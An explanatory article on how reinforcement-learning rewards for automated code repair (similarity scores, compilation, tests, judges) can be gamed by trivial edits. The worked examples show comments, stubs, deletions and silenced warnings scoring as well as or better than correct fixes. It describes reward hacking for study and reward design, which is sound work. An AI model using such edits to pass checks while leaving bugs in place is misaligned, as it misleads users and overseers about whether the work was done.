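# Trivial edits and reward hacking in code repair trained by reinforcement learning

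## How is a model rewarded for fixing code, and what counts as a trivial edit?

Automated program repair uses software to fix faults in other software. Most current systems rely on a large language model, which reads the faulty code, usually with a bug report or error message, and writes a changed version. Developers train these models in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model pairs of faulty and repaired code, and it learns to reproduce the repairs. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own repairs, a scoring procedure gives each one a number (the reward), and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to write repairs like those that scored well.

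No general procedure can confirm that a bug is gone, so developers score a repair on something they can compute: how closely it resembles a human-written repair, whether the code compiles, whether it passes tests, or whether another language model rates it favorably. A trivial edit is a change that repairs nothing, such as adding a comment or removing the faulty function, and it can earn credit under any of these measures.

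### One training step

The model being trained is called the policy. Each of its attempts at a repair task is a rollout, and the changes a rollout makes to the code are a patch. Many tasks come with a reference fix, which is the human developer's original repair. Papers also call this the gold, golden, oracle or ground-truth patch.

Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on bugs from GitHub, the code-hosting site. Their tasks come from pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's code. They kept requests that developers had merged and that had a bug report attached, and took the merged change as the reference fix. One step of their training runs as follows:

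1. The training program draws 32 tasks. Each prompt contains the bug report and the full text of the relevant files, including some files that need no edit.
2. The policy writes 16 patches for each task, or 512 in all. The model picks its words partly at random, so the 16 attempts usually differ.
3. A scoring function gives every rollout a reward. In SWE-RL the reward for a well-formed patch is its textual similarity to the reference fix.
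4. The algorithm compares the rewards of rollouts on the same task and updates the policy once.

The team repeated this 1,600 times. Other groups use different numbers and rewards. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model at Microsoft Research with 32 tasks and 8 rollouts per task, and scored the rollouts with tests. In *CCrepairBench*, Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2025) also took 8 rollouts per task, where each task was to fix C++ code that does not compile.

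Step 4 is where the reward turns into learning. SWE-RL and CCrepairBench both use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics. An older method, PPO, needs a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it and takes the average reward of the group as the expectation. For a group of G rollouts on one task, with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

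$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The advantage is the number of standard deviations by which a rollout's reward is above or below the group's average. The update raises the probability of the text in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. To keep the policy from moving too far, a clip limits the effect of any single update, and a penalty discourages drift from a frozen earlier copy of the model. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout gets the same advantage, so if a patch with a positive advantage contains one good line and five useless ones, the update reinforces all six.

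### Only differences within a group count

If two of eight rollouts earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Adding 0.5 to every reward raises the mean by 0.5 and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so all eight advantages stay the same.

If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to learning. *F-GRPO* (2026), a study of how GRPO treats rare solutions, notes that this happens whether all the rollouts are right or all are wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that when a reward gives most of a group the same score, the group's contribution shrinks toward zero, however many of its rollouts were wrong. Kim and colleagues, whose algorithm is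 a relative of GRPO with the same kind of advantage, throw such groups away. To avoid producing them, for most of training they generated tasks that the current policy solved about half the time.

This has two consequences for trivial edits. First, if every attempt in a group is a trivial edit and all get the same reward, the group doesn't change the policy. Even if that reward is 0, training doesn't push the policy away from trivial edits, because the group contains no better attempt to push it towards.

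Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards removes their scale, so a small gap can count as much as a large one. If seven rollouts earn a reward of 0.90 and one earns 0.92, the higher-scoring rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and the rest get −0.38, the same as if it had earned 1 and the others 0. A trivial edit therefore only needs to outscore the other attempts at the same task to be reinforced. When no rollout in the group repairs the fault, the highest-scoring edit can be reinforced as strongly as a real repair would be.

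### Where the reward comes from

Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, surveyed more than 50 papers and sorted rewards into three families: checks by external tools, comparisons with a reference, and learned evaluators. In their scheme tests belong with the tools. For code repair it is useful to treat tests on their own, since a compiler comes with the programming language but somebody has to write the tests. That makes four sources:

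- A similarity reward measures how closely a patch matches the reference fix. It is available wherever a reference fix exists, and it costs very little because the code never has to run.
- Tool signals come from compilers, linters (programs that flag suspicious or untidy code) and static analysers (programs that look for faults without running the code). They need no reference fix, only code that the tool can process, and each rollout costs one run of the tool.
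- Tests run the patched code and check its results. They are available only where the project can run and has tests that cover the fault, and developers pay both for setting up that environment and for running it on every rollout.
- A judge is a language model that reads the patch and decides whether it is a real repair. It is available for almost any task, at the price of a call to what is often a large model for every rollout: Sun and colleagues describe a judge of around 72 billion parameters for a policy of 1.5 billion.

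The survey's advice is to start from the most faithful check that a task allows, but in practice the choice often depends on cost. Wei and colleagues chose similarity because running real projects is expensive and few come with an environment in which the code can run.

Several groups have since automated the construction of such environments. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen team, describes a pipeline that splits a merged pull request into the bug fix and the added tests, restores the project to its earlier state, and keeps the task only if the tests fail before the fix and pass after it. A rollout earns its reward by passing these tests. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) describes a stricter variant for short programs, in which a repair earns a reward of 1 only if it makes a failing test pass without breaking any test that used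 to pass.

Tests are probably the best of the four on most tasks. The Qwen team considers them scalable and fairly hard to fool, but says they check only a small part of what the user wanted. Judges check more of it, but a policy that keeps improving can learn to exploit them. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured the gaps in tests on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of GitHub bugs. A language model searched for patches that would pass a task's tests but behave differently from the reference fix. It found one for 22.4% of the tasks, and a stronger model raised that to 57.8%. A patch that behaves differently is not always wrong, so each rate is best read as an upper limit on how often that model found a wrong repair. Rajan also examined 873 patches that differed in text from the reference fix but had passed their tests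 and entered the training data of an open coding model. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of them to be wrong.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They distinguish the true reward, which captures what the designers want, from the proxy reward given to the training algorithm. Hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. A proxy is unhackable if increasing the expected proxy reward can never decrease the expected true reward.

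Skalse and colleagues show that this condition is very demanding. If every possible policy is allowed, including those that act partly at random, two reward functions satisfy it only when one of them is constant. A constant proxy gives every rollout the same score, so a policy can't learn anything from it. In principle, then, any proxy a policy can learn from leaves some room for hacking, and the practical question is how easily the policy finds a way to hack it.

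For code repair, the true reward depends on whether the fault is gone and the rest of the program still works. *The Verification Horizon* treats reward hacking as a special case of false positives, which are wrong patches that pass the check. False negatives, which are correct patches that fail the check, also harm training because the update pushes the policy away from good repairs.

The definition of reward hacking does not require intent. Some hacks are elaborate, such as when a policy with access to a whole computer may look up the published fix or tamper with the tests. Trivial edits are much simpler. They leave the scoring procedure unchanged and earn reward because it measures something other than repair.

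### Five kinds of trivial edit

The table gives one line of code for each kind. The fault in the first two rows is that `b` may be zero, and the fault in the third is a misspelt variable name.

| Kind | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No change | `return a / b` | `return a / b` |
| Cosmetic change | `return a / b` | `return a / b  # ratio` |
| Deletion of the faulty code | `log.write(mesage)` | (line removed) |
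| Stub | a faulty function `parse_date` | `def parse_date(text): return None` |
| Silenced warning | `List<String> names = (List<String>) raw;` | `@SuppressWarnings("unchecked") List<String> names = (List<String>) raw;` |

A model can produce an edit that changes nothing, because models often write a patch as an instruction to replace one piece of text with another, and the two pieces can be identical. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) gives the example of a patch that removes a print statement and puts the same statement back. In its checklist of invalid output, a response made up only of such patches is a critical fault, and a single one among real changes is a lesser fault.

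Cosmetic changes alter comments, spacing or names without changing what the program does. Deletion does change it, since the program loses whatever the faulty line was for. Sun and colleagues gave their judge a separate label for this, "Trivial Deletion". In a run that rewarded compilation alone, deletion accounted for 96% of the successful compilations. A stub keeps a function's name and arguments but replaces its whole body with a fixed answer.

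In the last row, which is Java, the original line treats a list of unknown contents as a list of strings, and the compiler warns that it cannot verify this. The annotation turns off the warning but leaves the risk. A similar edit in Python is to add a handler that catches every error and does nothing with it. Kim and colleagues' rubric for detecting reward hacking includes this case if the handler hides the error in the bug report. A narrow handler that suits the cause of the error is acceptable.

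Silencing a warning can also be correct. *CodeCureAgent* (2025), a system for handling static analyser warnings, first checks whether a warning is justified, then repairs the code if it is and suppresses the warning if it is not. One of its examples is a warning about an unused field in a Java class. The analyser's documentation recommends removing the field, but doing so breaks the program, and a later version of the analyser recognises the warning as a false alarm. Deletion can also be legitimate, when the faulty line should never have been there. The form of an edit is therefore not enough to show whether it is trivial. An edit is trivial if the code had a real fault and the edit either leaves the fault in place or removes it only by stopping the code that contained it from doing its job.

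Some worthless patches fall outside the five kinds because they contain new logic. Kim and colleagues describe a bug report in which a matrix routine fails on matrices with five or more rows, and a patch that sends those matrices to a different method without repairing the routine. They judge such a patch by whether it repairs the underlying behaviour in general. They add that a legitimate repair need not duplicate the reference fix.

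### A small example

The following Python function should return the average of the known values in a list, where `None` marks an unknown value.

```python
def mean_known(values):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for v in values:
        if v is not None:
            total += v
            count += 1
    return total / count
```

It works as long as the list contains at least one number. If every entry is `None`, then `count` is still 0 at the last line and the program crashes with a division by zero. The reference fix inserts two lines before the return:

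```python
    if count == 0:
        return 0
```

Suppose that the policy produces five rollouts for this task.

| Rollout | Patch | Behaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged code | none | Crashes on `[None, None]`, as before |
| Comment | adds `# average of the known values` before the return | Crashes on `[None, None]`, as before |
| Stub | replaces the whole body with `return 0` | Never crashes, but returns 0 for `[2, None, 4]`, where the answer is 3 |
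| Different correct fix | changes the last line to `return total / count if count else 0` | Gives the same result as the reference fix on every list |
| Wrong near-copy | inserts `if count == 1:` and, under it, `return 0` | Crashes on `[None, None]`, and now returns 0 for `[7, None]`, where the answer is 7 |

The first three are trivial edits. The near-copy differs from the reference fix by a single character, but it fails to repair the fault and also breaks the function for lists with exactly one known value, which worked before. The different correct fix repairs the fault completely, although it contains neither of the reference's two new lines.

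## How does a similarity reward work, and what does an edit that fixes nothing earn?

The main example of a similarity reward at scale is SWE-RL, which Wei and colleagues at Meta released in February 2025. The policy answers each task with search/replace edits: it quotes a passage from the existing file and writes the passage that should take its place. The reward R then follows a two-part rule:

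$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the answer is malformed} \\ \text{similarity}(\text{patch}, \text{reference fix}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The similarity is a number from 0 to 1. The team's published code includes an example with a two-line Python function that sorts a list. The reference fix adds type annotations to the first line. An answer that makes the same change earns 1.0, because its patch is identical to the reference fix.

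The name "SWE RL" can mislead because it has also become a general label for reinforcement learning on software engineering. For example, NVIDIA's *SWE RL Case Study* (2026) describes a training environment that gives a reward of 1 if the final unit tests pass, with no comparison to a reference fix.

### What SWE-RL achieved

The trained model solved 41.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. In early 2025 this was the best result for a medium-sized model and comparable with commercial models such as GPT-4o. For each of the 500 problems, the model wrote 500 candidate patches, and the system used generated tests to choose which one to submit. With 20 candidates per problem the result was 33.6%, and with 160 it was 40.0%. The number of tests mattered less. One test sample per problem gave 38.8%, and 20 gave 41.0%.

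Tests therefore did not affect the reward, but they helped select the final patch. A trivial edit would usually fail a test that reproduces the bug, so the final patches could include few trivial edits even if the policy wrote many.

Wei and colleagues ran a second experiment that shows the effect of the training more clearly. They trained another model in the same way, except that a well-formed patch earned 1 if it matched the reference fix exactly and 0 if it didn't. They then gave both models the files that needed changing and had each generate only one patch per problem.

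| Reward | Well-formed answers | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match (0 or 1) | 94.2% | 29.0% |
| Graded similarity (0 to 1) | 95.6% | 34.8% |

The average exact-match reward was still about zero when training ended. According to the team, real patches vary too much for a model to reproduce them exactly. If all 16 rollouts on a task are well formed but none matches exactly, they all earn 0 and the policy learns nothing from them.

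Trivial edits can't exploit an exact-match reward, but nearly every genuine attempt at a repair also scores zero. The graded reward gives partial credit for resembling the reference fix, so the policy can learn from most tasks. But a trivial edit can also partly resemble the reference fix, sometimes more closely than a correct repair does.

### How the score is computed

SWE-RL gets its similarity score from Python's *difflib*, a standard module for comparing sequences. The module's `SequenceMatcher` class looks for the longest unbroken stretch that two sequences have in common. It then repeats the search in what remains to the left and to the right of that stretch, until it finds no more matches. The score is

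$$\text{ratio} = \frac{2M}{T}$$

where M is the number of matched elements and T is the total number of elements in the two sequences together. The factor of 2 is there because each match uses up one element from each sequence. Identical sequences score 1, and sequences with nothing in common score 0. As a rule of thumb, according to the documentation, a ratio above 0.6 means a close match.

An element can be a character, a line or almost any other unit, and the choice affects the score. The order of the sequences also affects it. Comparing "tide" with "diet" gives 0.25, while comparing "diet" with "tide" gives 0.5. The score also depends on how the program breaks ties. When several shared stretches are equally long, it takes the one that starts earliest in the first sequence, which limits what it can match afterwards.

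The other is a shortcut for long sequences. If a sequence has at least 200 elements, the program treats an element as junk when its repeats make up more than 1% of the sequence. This makes sense when comparing lines, because the frequent ones are often blank. But when comparing characters, it also treats spaces and most common letters as junk, so a developer who wants every character to count has to turn the shortcut off.

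### Scores for the five rollouts

The reference fix adds two lines to the eight-line `mean_known` function from the previous section, so the repaired version has ten. Suppose the reward compares each rollout's version of the whole function with the repaired version, line by line. The last column gives the advantage GRPO would assign if these five rollouts formed a group.

| Rollout | M | T | Score | Advantage |
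|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong near-copy | 9 | 20 | 0.90 | +0.67 |
| Unchanged code | 8 | 18 | 0.89 | +0.63 |
| Comment | 8 | 19 | 0.84 | +0.46 |
| Different correct fix | 7 | 18 | 0.78 | +0.23 |
| Stub | 1 | 12 | 0.17 | −1.98 |

The unchanged code scores 0.89 because all eight of its lines also appear in the repaired version. The other correct fix rewrites the last line, so it has one fewer matching line. The version with an added comment matches as many lines as the unchanged code but scores slightly lower because of its extra line. Only the stub scores badly, because it removes nearly all the code. Even its `return 0` doesn't match the reference's, because the two lines are indented differently.

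The only correct repair in the group ranks fourth out of five. Its advantage is still positive, so the update makes it more likely, but the update reinforces doing nothing almost three times as strongly.

The correct fix gets even that small encouragement only because the stub's low score pulls down the average. If the policy hadn't produced the stub, the other four advantages would be +0.99 for the near-copy, +0.76 for the unchanged code, −0.21 for the comment and −1.55 for the correct fix, so training would push the policy away from the only patch that works.

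Longer files bring the scores closer together without solving the problem. If a file has n lines and the reference fix inserts k lines, the unchanged file scores

$$\frac{2n}{2n + k}$$

For a 500-line file and a two-line fix, this is 1000/1002, or 0.998. If `mean_known` is inside such a file, the different correct fix scores 0.996. The gap is only 0.002, but GRPO's advantages don't depend on the scale of the rewards. Among the same four rollouts, the unchanged file gets an advantage of +0.90 and the correct fix gets −1.51, much as before.

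### Comparing patches instead of files

SWE-RL compares patches rather than whole files, and it matches characters rather than lines. Comparing patches leaves out most of the unchanged code, though not always all of it. The usual patch format, the unified diff, marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign, and includes some unchanged lines around them to show where the change belongs. By default, Python includes three of these context lines on each side. In the example, the reference patch therefore consists of three context lines, the two new lines, and the final `return` line as context.

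The next table gives the scores for the five rollouts as patches, with and without context lines, compared both by line and by character. The rollout's patch is the first sequence and the reference fix is the second. The patches have no header lines, and their plus and minus signs count as characters.

| Rollout | With context, by lines | With context, by characters | Changed lines only, by lines | Changed lines only, by characters |
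|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong near-copy | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Comment | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Different correct fix | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Stub | 0 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Unchanged code | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unchanged code, which came second when the reward compared whole functions, now never earns anything. Its patch is empty, so M is 0 whatever the reference fix contains.

The comment, by contrast, outscores the correct repair in three of the four columns and ties with it in the other. With context lines, the reason is much the same as before. The comment leaves the final `return` line unchanged, so that line still matches, while the repair replaces it.

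Without context lines, a comparison by characters mostly measures coincidental matches. The comment's patch matches 11 characters of the reference: a plus sign, four spaces of indentation and a few stray letters. The repair's patch matches 12, but it has to list both the old line and the new one, which makes it about twice as long as the comment's patch, so its ratio is lower. The scores can also change with the order of the sequences. When the reference fix comes first, the comment's score falls from 0.31 to 0.28.

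If the score compares only the changed lines, as whole lines, the comment and the stub earn nothing, but neither does the correct fix. The wrong near-copy is then the only rollout with a reward, and its advantage is +2.0 against −0.5 for each of the others. It ranks first under every version of the score, because counting matching text cannot show that its one wrong character decides whether the program crashes.

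One small function can't show how often such reversals happen in real projects, and the different correct fix would have scored better if it had also used the line `if count == 0:`. There is some broader evidence on the effect of context. *Excision Score* (2025) proposes a measure for edits that ignores the text they share with the original. It compares how well various text measures agree with test results on HumanEvalFix, a set of faulty functions with tests. The new measure's correlation with the test results was 12% better than that of SARI, its nearest competitor, and over 21% better than that of standard measures such as BLEU, which counts overlapping phrases. When the researchers added more shared context to the examples, the lead grew to 20% over SARI and over 30% over the standard measures.

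That experiment supports the view that unchanged code makes a similarity score less informative about whether a patch works. It didn't involve training a policy, so it doesn't show what such a measure would do as a reward.

### Rules for a patch that changes nothing

In these examples, doing nothing earns from 0 to 0.89 (or 0.998 in the long file), depending only on what the program compares. A designer can also set the reward for doing nothing with an explicit rule.

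Under SWE-RL's two-part rule, an edit whose search text and replacement text are the same produces an empty patch. The reward is 0 if the program accepts the answer as well formed and −1 if it counts such an edit as malformed. Either way, a rollout that leaves the code unchanged can't gain from the similarity score. Wei and colleagues reworked their code before publishing it and warn that it may differ from the version they used internally, so it is imperfect evidence of what happened in the original run.

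A program that handles several files can easily reward a rollout that changes nothing. Two empty patches are identical sequences, and Python gives identical sequences a ratio of 1.0. Suppose a task shows the policy five files, only one of which needs a change, and the reward is the average similarity over all five. A rollout that changes nothing scores 1.0 on four files and 0 on the other, for an average of 0.8. The published SWE-RL function requires only the files that the reference fix changes, which avoids the problem in this case.

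Other designers have written explicit penalties. *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (2025) trains software agents that can receive small rewards for individual steps of a task. If the final patch is empty or missing, the agent loses those step rewards and gets a negative reward for the task as a whole. The reward for Nemotron-Cascade, a family of NVIDIA models, is zero for unchanged code.

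Such rules block only one kind of trivial edit, and a policy can get around them by adding a comment. A harsher penalty for unchanged code can even raise the advantage of another trivial edit. In the scores by characters with context lines, when the unchanged code earns 0, the advantages are +0.25 for the correct fix, +0.59 for the comment and −0.10 for the stub. If the unchanged code earns −1 instead, the group's average drops, and the advantages rise to +0.39 for the correct fix and +0.23 for the stub, so training now encourages the stub. The comment, at +0.55, still has a higher advantage than the correct fix.

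### Has this happened in training?

There seems to be no published training run in which a similarity reward taught a policy to write trivial edits, though the run by Sun and colleagues shows this happening with a reward that checks only compilation. The case against similarity rewards rests on calculations like the ones above and on the guards that designers have added against empty patches. These guards are weaker evidence than an observed failure, since a careful designer may add one without having seen the problem.

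SWE-RL's results suggest that this weakness need not ruin a training run. The model trained with the graded reward solved 34.8% of the problems with one patch each, and SWE-bench counts a problem as solved only if the project's tests pass. The model also improved on tasks outside its training. Its score rose from 76.2 to 79.9 on HumanEval+, which tests writing short functions, and from 60.5 to 71.6 on a test of finding an input that makes a program produce a given output. Its mathematics score rose from 63.2 to 73.7 under strict rules for formatting the answer, but the real gain was smaller, because the original model already scored 70.9 under looser rules. A policy that had converged on adding comments would be unlikely to improve in these ways.

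Trivial edits could still score highest on some tasks, despite these averages. With a model as large as SWE-RL's and 16 rollouts per task, there is a fair chance that at least one rollout comes close to the reference fix and outscores any comment-only edit. A smaller model or harder bugs would probably produce more groups in which no rollout comes close, and in those groups a patch that barely changes the code may well score highest.

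## Why does comparison with a single reference fix reject correct repairs?

When a similarity reward compares only the changed lines, unchanged code scores 0, but repairs worded differently from the reference fix also score lower. In the `mean_known` example, the different correct fix shares no whole line with the reference, so it scores 0, the same as unchanged code. The wrong near-copy scores 2/4, or 0.5, because its `return 0` line matches. Without the near-copy, all four remaining rollouts would score 0, and the policy would learn nothing from the task even though one of its attempts had repaired the bug. Wei and colleagues' exact-match reward is the extreme case of this problem.

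### How correct repairs come to differ from the reference

Most bugs have more than one correct repair. Liu, Bissyandé and colleagues (2020), in *On the Efficiency of Test Suite based Program Repair*, collected Java patches that researchers had accepted as correct although they differed from the developer's own. From these they wrote down the rules that the researchers seemed to be following. A patch could count as equivalent if, for example:

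- it used an `if` statement where the developer used a conditional expression;
- it wrote out a range check where the developer called a method that performs the same check;
- it returned early where the developer added a condition to the final `return`;
- it threw the same exception with a different message;
- it checked for more null values than the developer did;
- it left in unnecessary code that the developer had removed.

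The different correct fix for `mean_known` falls under the first rule, with the roles reversed. Most of these differences make a patch lose at least one matching line when its changed lines are compared with the reference's. Extra null checks can change a program's behavior on some inputs, so the rules describe what reviewers accept, which is looser than strict equivalence.

The policy has no way to infer what name the developer chose for a new local variable, and if it picks a different one, every line that uses the variable fails to match the reference. Training on a single wording can also make a model depend on particular names. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SeCuRepair*, took ten security bugs that existing models had repaired correctly and renamed local variables in the faulty code. The models then failed on 40% to 70% of them. In one case, a model had added the right check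 on a variable called `plenbytes`, but when the variable was renamed `nbytes`, it inserted an irrelevant function call instead. These models were trained by supervised fine-tuning and tested on only ten bugs, so the result only hints at what a similarity reward might teach.

A correct repair can also be in a different place from the reference fix. If a function crashes on a certain value, a developer can make the function handle the value or stop its caller from passing it. Either may be right, depending on what the rest of the program expects, but the two patches may have no lines in common.

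Finally, the reference fix often contains changes unrelated to the bug. *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (2020) estimates that only 22% to 38% of the changed lines in a bug-fixing commit contribute to the fix. Much of the rest is in documentation and tests. In production code alone, well over half of the changed lines contribute to the fix, and the share may be as high as 93%.

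These figures put a ceiling on what a minimal repair can earn. Suppose a patch reproduces exactly the lines that matter and nothing else. If those lines make up a share s of the reference fix, the similarity is

$$\frac{2s}{1+s}$$

A perfect repair scores only between 0.36 and 0.55 when s is between 0.22 and 0.38. These scores are around 0.5, the level below which *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found text similarity an unreliable guide for training. Leaving out documentation and tests raises the highest possible score considerably, to 0.89 at s = 0.8.

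Some reference fixes don't repair the bug. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a commit to the graphics library Skia that a public dataset lists as the fix for a memory error. The commit leaves the faulty code in place but deletes a macro, which changes how the testing program reads its input, so the recorded input no longer causes a crash. A similarity reward would give the highest score for reproducing this commit and very little for repairing the error.

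### Different text and different behaviour

In Rajan's audit of training data, only 280 (7%) of the 3,973 patches that had passed their tests had the same text as the reference fix. To estimate how often the others were wrong, Rajan ran 873 of them alongside the reference fixes, on inputs that a language model had chosen to exercise the changed code.

| Finding | Share of the 873 differing patches |
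|---|---|
| Behaved differently on at least one input | 60.7% |
| Behaved differently on a case the bug report describes | 19.4% |
| Judged wrong by a model reviewer | 6.9% |

An exact-match reward would therefore have rejected 93% of the patches in this dataset, but the reviewer found fault with only about one in fourteen of those. Each script tried only 6 to 12 inputs and no person checked the verdicts, so some wrong patches probably went undetected. Still, a very large number would have to have gone undetected to justify rejecting every patch whose text differs from the reference fix.

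Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, looked for differences in behaviour more systematically. They took 877 patches by three repair systems that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. Their tool, PatchDiff, compares each patch with the reference fix as follows:

1. It skips patches that are identical to the reference fix apart from comments.
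2. It runs the project's tests and records which functions lead to the changed code.
3. It gives a language model both patches and the relevant code, and asks for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other.
4. It runs each such test 20 times with each patch, and keeps it only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. In a subset of 133 patches used to compare PatchDiff with other test generators, 15 were identical to the reference fix, 56 behaved differently from it, and one could not be parsed. The other 61 had different text, but no test found a difference in behaviour. A better test might still find one, but the result suggests that different text with the same behaviour is common, at least among patches that pass their tests.

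The team then examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand to see what caused the difference.

| Cause of the different behaviour | Patches |
|---|---|
| Both patches make the same change, but implement it differently | 36 |
| The generated patch changes something that the reference leaves alone | 21 |
| The two patches have no change in common | 16 |
| The generated patch lacks a change that the reference makes | 4 |

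Extra changes were about five times as common as missing ones. Of the 77 patches, the team judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They couldn't decide on the other 51, usually because the bug report didn't specify the relevant behaviour. In one such case, users of the plotting library Matplotlib couldn't save a figure to a file and load it again. The generated patch removes the figure's link to its drawing surface when the figure is loaded, while the reference fix keeps the link available. The person who reported the bug asked only for saving to work. In two of the four correct cases, the difference came from a change in the reference fix that was unrelated to the bug.

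Wang and colleagues studied how far SWE-bench overstates success and estimate that 11.0% of passing patches are incorrect. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), an audit of such evidence, warns that this kind of extrapolation depends on how the sample was drawn. For a similarity reward, the 51 undecided patches matter just as much, because in those cases the reference fix records one developer's choice, which a policy can't work out from the bug report.

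Tests can have the same weakness when developers write them with one fix in mind. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models most often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had flawed tests that rejected functionally correct solutions. Running the code avoids penalising a repair for its wording, but it can still penalise a correct repair that behaves differently in some detail the tests happen to check.

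### Comparing structure instead of text

If wording is the problem, a reward could compare the structure of the two programs instead. Many attempts build on CodeBLEU (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020), a score designed for evaluating generated code. It is a weighted sum of four parts: ordinary BLEU, a version of BLEU that gives more weight to the programming language's keywords, the overlap between syntax trees, and the overlap in data flow. A syntax tree represents how a program is built from statements and expressions. Data flow records which earlier values each variable depends on.

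Yang and colleagues use a similar combination as a reward for repairing security bugs in C and C++. They chose it because their datasets rarely include what is needed to build and run the code. Code that can't be parsed earns 0. For any other repair ŷ, compared with a reference y, the reward is the plain average of four scores:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p_n\right)$$

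$$\text{Sim}_{AST} = \frac{|S(\hat y)\cap S(y)|}{|S(y)|} \qquad \text{Sim}_{DFG} = \frac{|E(\hat y)\cap E(y)|}{|E(y)|}$$

$$\text{Sim}_{CFG} = \frac{k(\hat y,y)}{\sqrt{k(\hat y,\hat y)\,k(y,y)}}$$

In the first formula, pₙ is the share of the repair's n-token sequences that also occur in the reference, and BP is a penalty for repairs shorter than the reference. S is the set of sub-trees in the syntax tree, and E is the set of data-flow links. The last score compares control flow, the order in which statements can run. The function k measures how similar two control-flow graphs are by comparing the surroundings of their nodes.

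The syntax-tree and data-flow scores divide only by the size of the reference. They therefore measure how much of the reference the repair contains, and unnecessary code lowers them only slightly.

The table shows the first three scores, computed on whole versions of `mean_known`. BLEU uses sequences of up to four tokens. The other two ignore variable names, following Ren and colleagues. The exact values depend on the parser.

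| Rollout | BLEU | Syntax tree | Data flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong near-copy | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Different correct fix | 0.80 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Unchanged code | 0.77 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

BLEU scores the correct fix slightly higher than unchanged code only because its length penalty lowers the score of the unchanged code, which is shorter. Without that penalty, the unchanged code would score 0.95 and the correct fix 0.87. If BLEU compares only the changed lines, the correct fix scores 0 because it shares no sequence of three tokens with the reference. The near-copy also scores 0 because every sequence of four tokens includes its one wrong token.

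The correct fix also gets a lower syntax-tree score than the unchanged code. It contains 13 of the reference's 21 distinct sub-trees, while the unchanged code contains 14. A conditional expression and an `if` statement are different structures, so the correct fix gets no credit for its new logic, and it loses the match on the final `return` statement.

The data-flow score gives the correct fix full marks because, after the loop, the fix and the reference both read `total` once and `count` twice. The unchanged code reads `count` only once, but it also gets full marks because the formula counts each distinct link once.

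Comparing control flow doesn't separate the correct fix from the unchanged code any better. The correct fix makes its whole decision inside a single `return` statement, so if each statement is one node, its graph has the same shape as the unchanged code's and the two get the same score. The correct fix would score higher with a parser that treats the conditional expression as a branch.

The correct fix averages 0.004 below unchanged code across the four scores. A small change in the counting, such as counting every read of a variable separately, could reverse that order. Either way, the near-copy ranks first, with an average of about 0.98, because none of the structural scores depends on which number `count` is compared with. Ren and colleagues give a similar example, in which a function returns `x` when it should return `y`. Its BLEU score is 95.47 out of 100 and its syntax-tree match is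 perfect. The data-flow score detects that error because it involves a variable rather than a number.

The structural scores handle renaming better. In another of Ren and colleagues' examples, the candidate differs from the reference only in the name of a local variable, and its syntax tree and data flow match perfectly. The total score is still well below 100 because half the weight is on matching words.

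### Does training on structure work better?

Yang and colleagues tested their reward on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They first trained it with GRPO on BLEU alone and then switched to the full reward. The switch raised its CodeBLEU score by 7.67% relative to the BLEU-only version.

This is weak evidence that the model repairs more bugs, because nobody ran the repaired programs. CodeBLEU includes three of the four components of the new reward, so the score would probably rise even if the number of working repairs did not. The full-reward stage also seems to have started from the model already trained on BLEU, in which case some of the gain could come from the additional training.

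Yang and colleagues asked four people with security experience to rate repairs of 309 bugs on a scale from 1 to 5, according to how closely each repair matched the meaning of the reference fix. The complete system averaged 2.83, against 2.63 for GPT-4o and 1.99 for VulMaster, an earlier repair model. It received the top rating for 31 repairs, compared with 19 for GPT-4o and 3 for VulMaster. One of its repairs tests a pointer with `!descr->fields` where the developer wrote `descr->fields == nullptr`, which means the same. The system also differed from the others in its training examples and the order of its tasks, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of the reward. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their reward still depends on a reference and call it a middle ground.

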